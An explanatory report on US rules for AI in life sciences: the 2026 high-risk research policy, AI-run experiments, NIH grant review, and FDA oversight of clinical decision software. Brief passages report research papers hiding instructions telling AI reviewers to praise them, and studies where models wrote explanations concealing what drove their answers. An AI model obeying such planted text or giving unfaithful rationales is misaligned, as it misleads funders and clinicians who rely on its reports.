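Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it can do something new. Most of it is harmless, but a small part could make a pathogen more dangerous. A federal policy issued in 2024 would have put such work under stricter review from May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than a year.

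The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. It also bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still get money, but it has to go through several people first:

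1. The principal investigator decides whether the project could meet the definition, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the investigator and an institutional panel of at least five experts assess the risks and benefits, and plan how to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

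The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that projects carry no such risk. If funded work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the investigator must stop the work at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. An institution or investigator that fails to recognize and report such research can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review bodies exist.

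ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the categories are too broad and will hinder the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the research. The objection has some force, because "potential" here means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and experts could reasonably disagree about that. Some investigators will probably avoid useful work that might fall within the categories, because they could face a five-year ban. But the lists of named pathogens and experiments in older policies could miss a danger that nobody had thought to list.

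The policy does not ban a project that only designs organisms on a computer unless it involves an entity of concern, but it does apply to a plan to make a dangerous design in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology instead of barring funds for it. This approach leaves an odd gap, because the policy counts dangerous information among the possible harms to society, and a design can be dangerous information before anybody builds it.

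### When AI designs or runs the experiment

In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, described Robin, a group of AI agents that read the literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. Robin suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments on cultured human cells.

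In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed reactions that make protein without living cells, robots ran them, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the model had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Staff still prepared and loaded the materials.

Neither project used animals, so neither needed an animal care committee. The NIH guidelines exempt DNA and RNA outside cells, organisms and viruses unless somebody has modified them to enter cells, so the thousands of reactions at Ginkgo would probably have been exempt even at a university with NIH funding. If the model had been designing genes for live bacteria at such a university, the principal investigator would have been responsible for checking which rules applied. Where the guidelines require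 prior approval, the investigator may not start or modify the work without it, whether a person or a model proposed the change.

Suppose a university uses an NIH grant to test Robin's drug on rabbits, and the system suggests changes as results come in. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) sorts changes mainly by their effect on animals and staff.

| Change the AI proposes | Who has to agree |
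|---|---|
| Switch from rabbits to pigs | The committee, or its designated member |
| Use a more painful or invasive procedure | The committee, or its designated member |
| Try a different experimental drug | A veterinarian, if the committee has already approved a policy covering such changes |
| Inject the animals more often | A veterinarian, on the same condition |
| Use more rabbits | Administrative staff, if an approved policy allows it |
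| Use fewer rabbits | Nobody |

Institutions can be stricter. UCLA's *Significant Changes* requires the investigator to get approval before making any change to an approved activity. Under either rule, an investigator can describe a range of doses in the original proposal. If the committee approves the range, software could probably choose within it without fresh approval, because the protocol hasn't changed. This seems the sensible way to run such an experiment, but the width of the range is very important, because approving "any dose the model recommends" would put almost no limit on the dose.

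The software can't become the responsible person either. The committee must approve any change of principal investigator, and everyone who joins the project must be adequately trained and enrolled in an occupational health programme. In the UK, the requirement for a personal licence would make it difficult to leave an injection robot unattended. At an American university, if an AI-designed procedure hurts the rabbits more than the protocol allows, the investigator has to answer to the committee, which can suspend the work. The institution must report any suspension to the NIH.

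Machines have more freedom to monitor animals than to act. Cameras and sensors in a cage can track an animal's movement and breathing all night, which no technician does. But US rules require daily observation of the animals, and the standard guide that NIH-funded institutions follow calls for the observer to be a person trained to recognize illness. Sensors can add to that check, but it isn't clear that they can replace it. USDA's *IACUC Protocol Review* also lists a duty to get timely and accurate information about health problems to the attending veterinarian, and an automatic alert could do that well.

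Monitoring is harder in pathogen research because the danger may be a result nobody was looking for. The federal definition covers what research achieves as well as what it seeks, so it can apply even if the investigator didn't intend the outcome. An automated laboratory could produce such a result overnight and start the next round before anyone had read the data. The policy doesn't forbid software that halts the run and alerts the investigator, and it would be unwise to let a system choose its own next experiment with a pathogen without such software.

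## Who decides which research gets funded

Animal and biosafety committees can stop an experiment, but they don't fund research. In the United States, the money for biomedical research often comes from the NIH, which spends roughly $48 billion a year, mostly on grants to outside laboratories. When the NIH rejects an application, it doesn't forbid the research, but few university laboratories can do much of it without a grant.

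| Stage | Who decides | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Congress and the president | Yearly appropriations act |
| Scientific review | A panel made up mostly of outside experts | Section 492 of the Public Health Service Act (42 U.S.C. 289a); 42 CFR part 52h |
| Advisory council | Scientists and members of the public | 42 U.S.C. 284a and 289a-1 |
| Award | The director of an NIH institute, or an official acting for the director | 42 U.S.C. 284; 42 CFR 52h.7 |

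Congress sets a total for each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, and mostly leaves the choice of projects to the agency. Congress has not yet passed a full budget for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A stopgap law lets agencies spend at the 2026 rate until December 11 (Nonprofit Brief, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*, 2026).

Section 492 requires the health secretary to set rules for peer review, and part 52h contains them. Federal employees can fill at most a quarter of a panel's seats. According to NIH (2026), at least three members write critiques of each application and score its likely overall impact from 1 to 9. The panel generally discusses only the better-scoring half, then every member scores those applications and NIH averages the scores. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, NIH cancelled more than 370 panel meetings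 that were due to cover over 24,000 applications. NIH could not make the awards without the meetings, so staff had to reschedule them, as Reed (2025) explained in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*.

Applications then go to the advisory council, which has up to 18 appointed members, about a third of them from the general public. The council usually approves most applications as a group. A project needs the support of both bodies, so reviewers can block a grant, but under the regulations on govinfo a panel's recommendation is only advice to the official who makes the award.

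Officials have wide discretion over which recommended projects to fund, with one exception. Since 1993 the statute has required the health secretary to convene an ethics board before withholding money from a recommended project on ethical grounds. If the board favours funding, the secretary can refuse only by finding its advice arbitrary and capricious. The secretary does not need to convene a board to withhold money for budgetary reasons or because priorities have changed.

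NIH is giving its officials more discretion over which applications to fund. Many institutes used to set a payline, a cut-off score that largely determined which applications got money. In November 2025 the agency announced that institutes should instead weigh the whole review alongside their priorities and budgets. In August 2026 it proposed to stop reporting overall scores and instead label applications in the top quarter "most competitive", those in the next quarter "competitive", and the rest "not discussed". NIH argues that scores are imperfect at telling applications apart and that people rely on them too much. The evidence on peer review largely supports this. But under the proposal, applicants, the council and NIH's own program staff would not see the final score, so it would be harder to notice when an official passed over a much better-rated project. NIH took comments until October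 13.

### Conflicts of interest

Part 52h generally disqualifies a reviewer who could gain any money directly from the application, or who receives more than $10,000 a year from the applicant or the applicant's institution. It also disqualifies one who works for the institution or is negotiating for a job there. The interests of the reviewer's spouse, parents, children and anyone the reviewer has worked closely with in the past three years count too. A reviewer who only appears to have a conflict must also withdraw unless NIH grants a waiver. A panel that meets regularly can't review an application from one of its own members, because colleagues may not be objective about each other.

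Critics have also worried about the institutes, which have an interest in the fields they fund. In March 2025 NIH moved to centralize first-stage review in one office, separate from the institutes that make the awards. A former NIH adviser told Axios that this could be fairer if the agency did it well (*NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research*, 2025).

All these rules are written for reviewers who have an employer, a family and a career, and a language model has none of these. But the company that sells the model may well have customers among the applicants or apply for grants itself, and part 52h has no provision for that.

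### What funders let AI do

NIH (2023) banned peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, in notice NOT-OD-23-149. It extended the ban to advisory councils and allowed possible exceptions for reviewers who need assistive technology. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated the prohibition. NIH's stated reason in 2023 was confidentiality, since nobody can guarantee where an online tool will send or store an unpublished idea. This reason would be much weaker if NIH ran its own secure model, so the ban doesn't commit the agency to the view that only people can judge science. NIH already uses AI widely for other work. According to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026), it counted 124 uses in fiscal 2025, up from 82 a year earlier, while its staff shrank by more than 4,000.

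Applicants can use AI within limits, which NIH tightened after finding that AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in one round. Under NOT-OD-25-132, in effect since September 2025, NIH (2025) doesn't consider an application to be the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed any section of it. Each principal investigator can submit at most six applications a year, apart from certain training and conference grants. If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation or end the grant.

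NIH uses software to look for AI-written text in grant applications. A flag from this software can lead to a scientist losing a grant, although reviewers are not allowed to use AI to help judge the science. Because detectors sometimes flag text that a person wrote, a careful human check probably matters more here than in most of the funding process.

Other funders have similar rules. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also cited confidentiality in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023). It prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" AI tools, as quoted in the University of Rochester's *Notice to research community* (2023), so the agency could still approve one. The Australian Research Council banned generative AI in peer review in July 2023 after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written, according to STM Publishing's *Science funding agencies say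 no to using AI for peer review*. In September 2024, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, adopted a policy that forbids assessors from using generative AI but lets applicants use it with care. The European Research Council allows applicants to use AI to search the literature, generate ideas or revise text, but holds them fully responsible for the proposal. Its reviewers must do their own assessments and keep proposals confidential.

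ARPA-H, a US agency that backs high-risk health research, allows more use of AI in proposal review. It is piloting secure language models that organize and summarize initial submissions in two programmes. *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* describes the pilot in a programme for AI-enabled research, and *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* describes the pilot in a programme to develop AI that cares for heart patients. Human experts remain responsible for every evaluation and decision. Whether their review is meaningful depends on how much of the original submissions they read. If a summary leaves out a proposal's best idea, the software may in effect have rejected the proposal, even though a person made the decision.

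The "la Caixa" Foundation, a private Spanish funder, has tested using models trained on its earlier competitions to flag health proposals that look unlikely to win. Human experts check the flagged proposals before the foundation rejects any. This saves reviewers' time, but the models learn from past panels' choices and may repeat those panels' mistakes.

### How reliably people judge applications

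NIH's peer reviewers don't agree very well. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH panels for a 2018 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, recruiting 43 cancer researchers to assess 25 real applications under NIH's procedures. Reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on its content.

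The study is weaker evidence against peer review than it seems, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding. Reviewers can agree that a proposal is bad much more easily than they can rank two good ones. Elena Erosheva and colleagues showed in 2021 that measured agreement can fall to about zero when a study includes only the best applications, even if reviewers agree moderately well over the full range.

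In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with peer-review scores one standard deviation worse produced about 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, after the economists adjusted for the investigators' records. But Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the grants that had scored in the top fifth and found that, among these, scores predicted productivity poorly. A 2011 study of 2,705 Australian health research proposals estimated that about 29% would have been funded or rejected depending on who happened to be on the panel.

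Panels can probably tell strong proposals from weak ones, but they seem to add little when they rank the best. This is a problem for a funder that can pay for only the top tenth or so, because the ranking at the top then largely determines which proposals it funds.

AI would not necessarily choose better. The best-known comparisons of AI and human reviewers concern finished papers rather than grant applications. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 31% of the points GPT-4 raised about papers in Nature journals matched those of a human reviewer, compared with about 29% overlap between two human reviewers. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. At a large machine-learning conference in 2025, researchers used AI to give feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen human reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received it revised their reviews. Neither study shows whether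 AI can choose which projects to fund, because a grant reviewer has to predict whether work will succeed before there are any results.

A fair test of AI grant review would also be hard to run, because funders learn how the projects they paid for turned out but rarely what the rejected ones would have produced. If a funder chose at random among good applications, it could see years later whether the panel or the model had made better predictions. An AI reviewer might also score the same application the same way every time and still undervalue a whole field. A panel partly avoids this problem because members with different tastes can object.

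### The 2025 order on grantmaking

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which gives political appointees a part in deciding which grants agencies award. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), requires each agency head to designate a senior appointee to run the process. Before an agency issues a discretionary award, a panel or program office must discuss the application with an appointee or the appointee's designee. Where applicable, the award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Peer review can continue as long as it stays advisory, but appointees must use their "independent judgment" and may not "routinely defer" to it.

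The order justifies this partly on grounds of quality, stating that outsiders can't reproduce many federally funded results, that agencies duplicate each other's work, and that applicants who can afford expert help in writing proposals have an advantage. These are real problems, but it isn't obvious that a political appointee is well placed to fix them. Seger (2025), writing for a federation of biology societies in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, called the order the latest attempt to subvert agencies' peer review.

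The order is still in force, but the regulation meant to carry it out is on hold. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed a rule that would write appointee review into the regulations governing federal grants. The rule would also let an agency end a grant when it decides that doing so is in its interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Congress responded with section 157 of the stopgap spending law, printed on govinfo, which bars OMB from issuing this rule or a substantially similar one through December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

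Section 157 delays the proposed OMB grants rule but does not affect the order. Agencies can still change their own policies, and the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that some are adopting parts of the proposal. The NSF instead removed the provisions that rested only on OMB's draft. In September 2026 the White House also considered an order that would have given OMB discretion over NIH grants. It dropped the plan after Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). Lim, Everett and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* that the plan could still return in another form.

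In July 2026 a federal judge held in *New Jersey v. OMB* that existing regulations don't let an agency revoke a grant just because the agency's priorities have changed since the award. The law firm Feldesman expects an appeal (*Court Ruling Limits Agencies’ Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities*, 2026). The Wisconsin DOJ (2026), which represented one of the winning states, said billions of dollars were at stake. But the ruling interprets regulations that OMB's proposal would rewrite, so it might not protect future grants.

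The official who makes the final decision on each award can follow the panel's advice or override it to serve the president's priorities. Both are forms of human oversight, but they could fund very different science.

### Must a person award public money?

The evidence on accuracy doesn't give a strong reason to keep people in charge of grants. The better reason concerns legitimacy, and it goes roughly like this:

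1. The people who spend public money must be people whom the public, or its representatives, can question and remove.
2. Nobody can question or remove an AI system in that way.
3. Choosing which applications to fund is a way of spending the money.
4. So an AI system may advise on grants but may not award them.

The first premise fits peer reviewers badly, because voters don't choose them and they discuss applications in meetings closed to the public. They satisfy it only because they advise the officials who make the decision. A political appointee satisfies it better, since the appointee answers to an elected president. Anyone who wants to use this argument against AI and also defend peer review from politicians needs an additional argument.

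Officials must spend money on the terms Congress set when it provided it, and for NIH those terms include review by scientists. This is a stronger reason for human oversight than expertise, because an AI system might one day judge science better than people do. A federal judge applied a similar principle to humanities grants that DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had chosen to cancel with some help from ChatGPT. According to the Miami Herald, the judge reasoned that Congress had not given DOGE authority to "identify, select or direct the termination of the grants". That reasoning would apply equally if DOGE's staff had read every application themselves.

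The second premise is weaker than it sounds. An agency can switch off a model much faster than it can dismiss a civil servant. People can also question a model about its scores for as long as they like, although its explanation may not match what produced them. A model loses nothing by being replaced, but whether that matters is part of the separate argument about individual accountability. For legitimacy, it might be enough that an official chose the model, can defend the choice and can lose their job over it.

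Some funders use lotteries to choose between eligible proposals. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some grants for unconventional research this way. Reviewers check that each proposal is viable and could be transformative, and a random draw picks the winners from those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw to separate applications that its panels can't rank, and the British Academy has used a similar method for small grants. In these draws nobody decides that the winner deserves the money more than the loser. Few people would call the awards illegitimate, because accountable people chose the method, set the conditions for entry and can stop using the lottery.

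Formula funding involves even less judgment. Under the Hatch Act, US officials divide part of the federal agricultural research money among the states using a formula that Congress wrote, based on figures such as each state's rural and farm populations. Executive Order 14332, which was designed to bring appointees' judgment into grantmaking, doesn't cover grants that agencies award under a statutory formula.

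The conclusion is therefore too strong. It seems that an accountable person must choose the rule for spending public money, but that person need not judge every application. An AI ranking could in principle be such a rule, but the official who adopts it has to answer for a rule that they can't fully state and that may change whenever the vendor updates the model. Lotteries and formulas don't have this problem, because anyone can check a draw or recalculate a formula. Applicants would also learn to write for the model. In 2025 journalists found research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

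A funder could reduce these problems by freezing the model's version, publishing its test results and having people re-score a random sample. That might be good enough for small grants, where a full panel can take more of applicants' and reviewers' time than the award justifies. This approach is harder to defend for a $20 million clinical trial network, whose applicants will reasonably want someone to be able to explain the decision. The argument also has less force against private funders, who are spending their own money.

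Current law gives NIH little room for such an experiment. A model can't replace the panel, because part 52h requires experts "qualified by training and experience" and its conflict-of-interest rules cover their relatives and jobs. An institute might be able to use a model, or a lottery, to choose among applications that the panel and council have already recommended, since the regulation prescribes no method for that step. But the 2025 order's ban on routine deference, which was aimed at appointees who follow scientists' advice, would probably also apply to an appointee who simply approved whatever a model ranked first.

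## How US device law depends on whether a clinician can check the software

The rules on grants, animals and volunteers mostly apply whatever software a scientist uses. Under US device law, however, whether a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a program to doctors depends partly on how much information the program gives them about the reasons for its advice.

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The FDA doesn't usually regulate AI for administrative work such as scheduling or billing, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. Because the definition depends on intended use, a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a device, but the same language model could become part of one if a company sold it for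 diagnosing rashes. Some products are borderline. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature that gives users personalized wellness advice based on their readings. The company said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices can go on sale without review. Other devices have three main routes to premarket authorization, the FDA's permission to sell.

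| Route | Typical device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to a device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | The FDA's controls can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, of safety and effectiveness |

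Most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, which often involves no new clinical trial, so authorization doesn't always mean that anyone has shown the software to improve patients' health. In December 2025 the FDA used this route to clear UpDoc, which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface built around a fixed protocol.

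### The four conditions of section 520(o)(1)(E)

In December 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the definition of a device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E), a software function is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
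2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

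In its January 2026 decision-support guidance, the FDA interprets each condition, and it reads the first one broadly. A photograph taken for non-medical reasons becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A "pattern" means repeated or sequential measurements, so the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, while a single laboratory glucose result is medical information. Even five successive intervals between heartbeats, taken from a patient's record, are a pattern. Software can use a radiologist's written report on a scan and remain exempt, but not if it analyses the scan itself.

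This first condition has little to do with whether a clinician can check the output. A radiologist can often check a flagged nodule by looking at the scan, probably more easily than a family doctor can check a risk score built from 40 variables. Yet the nodule software is always a device, while the risk score may not be. This seems to be partly because the FDA had regulated image-analysis software for many years before Congress wrote the exception.

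The FDA reads the second condition as covering the kind of information that clinicians exchange with each other or with patients. Accepted sources must support the information's relevance to the patient's care. A program that predicts heart attacks from blood pressure and smoking can qualify, but it becomes a device if the company adds genetic data with no established relevance to the prediction.

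The third condition covers only software for professionals. Decision support for patients or their families is still a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The software must also inform the clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it. A list of treatments meets this requirement, even if the software ranks them.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the company state who the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it uses. The company should also describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, with enough detail about the data for clinicians to judge whether their patients are similar. The output should include anything unusual about the individual case, such as a missing test result. Companies can meet the condition in other ways. The condition concerns what the software is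 meant to make possible, so an exempt program would not normally become a device just because a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it.

The exception doesn't cover software that meets the legal criteria for a Class III device. The health secretary can also withdraw the exception for a particular software function, after public comment, if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

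### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation failed the third condition. The January 6, 2026 version kept that reading of the statute, but the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This means that the FDA considers the software a device but doesn't plan to apply the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions.

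Doctors often have several reasonable antibiotics to choose from, so the FDA seems to be applying "only one option" generously. The test is also hard for a clinician to check, because the screen looks the same whether the program wrongly discarded the alternatives or there were none. The company is the first to judge whether its product qualifies, and because enforcement discretion is only a policy, the FDA can change it without Congress.

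The FDA does not extend this tolerance to urgent decisions. Its guidance pairs examples that differ mainly in how soon somebody has to act.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
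| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action |

The FDA explains that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 engineering conference paper. The January 29 correction removed time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition, so urgency now belongs under the fourth, although several of the guidance's examples still list both conditions. A sepsis alarm therefore remains a device even if it uses only the patient's record. In practice, hospitals used sepsis alarms built into their records systems for years before the FDA authorized its first AI sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024.

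In these cases the FDA's prior approval replaces the case-by-case review that a clinician has no time to do. The reasoning is sound, but it relies heavily on the clinician when the decision isn't urgent. A doctor who has a week to decide about a patient may still have only ten minutes to spend on the decision. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), an opinion article on a site for physicians, expresses doubt that transparency and clinician review will reliably work as safeguards.

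### One ranking in two designs

Suppose a company sells software that ranks depression treatments for a particular patient. It takes the diagnosis and demographics from the patient's record and searches a database of clinical studies for the treatments with the best reported results. Psychiatrists use it for decisions that can wait. The FDA has an example of such software that counts as a device, and a closely matching one for cancer drugs that does not. Applied to depression, the two designs look like this:

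| What the psychiatrist can see | Exempt design | Device design |
|---|---|---|
| The facts taken from the patient's record | Yes | Yes |
| The ranked list of authorized treatments | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies behind the ranking | Yes | No |
| Which studies best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications from the drug labels | Yes | No |

Both designs could run the same code and make the same mistakes. The company can decide for itself that the exempt design meets the four conditions and sell it without showing it to the FDA. To sell the other design, it would have to give the FDA evidence of how the software performs.

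This arrangement makes sense only if the psychiatrist's check can partly replace the FDA's, and it can. A psychiatrist might notice that the top-ranked drug ranks first because of one small trial in teenagers, or that its label warns against use with the patient's heart medicine. But treating one patient won't show whether following the ranking improves results on average, and reading the full reports of even five trials would take longer than most appointments. The guidance assumes that the user has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. The exemption does at least give companies a strong commercial reason to disclose those studies.

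### What counts as the basis of a language model's advice

The ranking software can list its studies because it searched for them. A language model has no such list unless its developer connects it to a search tool. The model computes its answer from billions of numbers set during training, and even the developer usually can't trace a recommendation to particular documents.

Its "basis" might mean that calculation, the reasons the model displays, the sources it cites, or the test results that suggest its advice is usually right. The guidance supports more than one of these readings. It recommends disclosing test results, but also treats a mammography program as a device partly because clinicians can't learn which key variables influenced the program's recommendations. The guidance mentions AI methods only in general terms, and none of its examples mentions a language model.

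A developer can publish a language model's test results, but it is much harder to show what influenced a particular answer, because the displayed reasons may not be the ones that produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. On new questions the models chose A more often, and they wrote plausible explanations for wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. These models are now old and the questions weren't requests for clinical advice, but the studies give little reason to treat a fluent explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer.

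That may not matter for every recommendation. Doctors' explanations are imperfect accounts of what made them think of a diagnosis, yet colleagues can still check whether the diagnosis is right. The displayed reasons could be a sufficient basis if they form a sound argument from facts the doctor can verify, however the model produced them.

Suppose a model recommends a reduced dose of a blood thinner for an 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. It lists her age, weight and kidney function as reasons and links to the drug's label. Her doctor can compare those figures with her record and the label in a minute or two, and will probably notice if the model has misread her weight. The doctor is much less likely to notice something the model has left out, such as a letter from another hospital about a drug that interacts with the blood thinner. To find the letter, the doctor would have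 to read the whole record, which they hoped to avoid by using the software.

So a displayed rationale helps a clinician catch false statements more than omissions. It probably helps least when several treatments are reasonable and the choice depends on how to weigh them, because a language model can argue persuasively for any of them. A company could strengthen its claim to the exemption by limiting its model to questions that a label or guideline largely settles, and by testing whether clinicians who use it notice errors planted in its advice. The guidance says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

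### Fewer disclosures in health records

Clinicians encounter a lot of predictive software inside electronic health records. HTI-1, a separate 2024 rule from HHS, required companies with federally certified records systems to give users access to 31 kinds of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including the data behind the tool and how well it had performed in tests. This requirement applied whether or not the tool was a medical device.

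HTI-5, a rule from October 2026, removes these disclosure duties for predictive tools. HHS, the FDA's parent department, proposed it in December 2025 as a deregulatory measure. The rule doesn't change section 520(o)(1)(E), so a company that wants an exemption must still let clinicians review the basis of the software's recommendations. But the FDA only recommends what to disclose, and it doesn't inspect exempt software before it goes on sale. The rule therefore makes it easier for companies to withhold information that the FDA is relying on clinicians to use.

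Losing the 31-item list may matter little to doctors, since few would open it during an appointment. It was more useful to hospital committees choosing between products. They can still demand the information in a contract, although that will be easier for a large hospital system than for a rural clinic.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says formal policy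 could be months or years away. It adds that the paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, or how its risk ratings relate to the three device classes.

The FDA would rate the risk of each function on two axes. The first is how serious the consequences could be if a user relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The second is what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the four levels of the second axis, with examples.

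| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Informational, action-directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised by a professional | Starting a set of clinical orders under a clinician's supervision |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision |

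The risk depends on more than the activity. Autonomously prescribing those antibiotics would rank below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit would rank high, though both only give information.

A company couldn't lower its rating just by rewording the software's output. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can start with general information and gradually turn into instructions for the patient.

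Under section 520(o)(1)(E), the user's ability to check the output can decide whether the FDA reviews a product at all, while on the proposed grid it would affect how much evidence the FDA expects. The FDA is considering a higher rating for measurements and similar functions because users often can't verify their basis. Functions for patients may also need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognize errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

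### Testing software as medicine tests doctors

A company can't test a chatbot that accepts any question on a representative set of inputs, as it can with ordinary diagnostic software. The FDA therefore suggests assessing the chatbot's competency, loosely following the way doctors train and qualify.

The first stage would resemble an exam, with the FDA choosing from ten elements listed by Innolitics according to the product's use and risk. These include recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. Excessive caution also counts against the product, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would do badly.

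The second stage would resemble supervised practice. A company might test the product on past cases, run it silently alongside real care, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. Some products would need a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start. The company would have to test the finished product rather than the language model inside it. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

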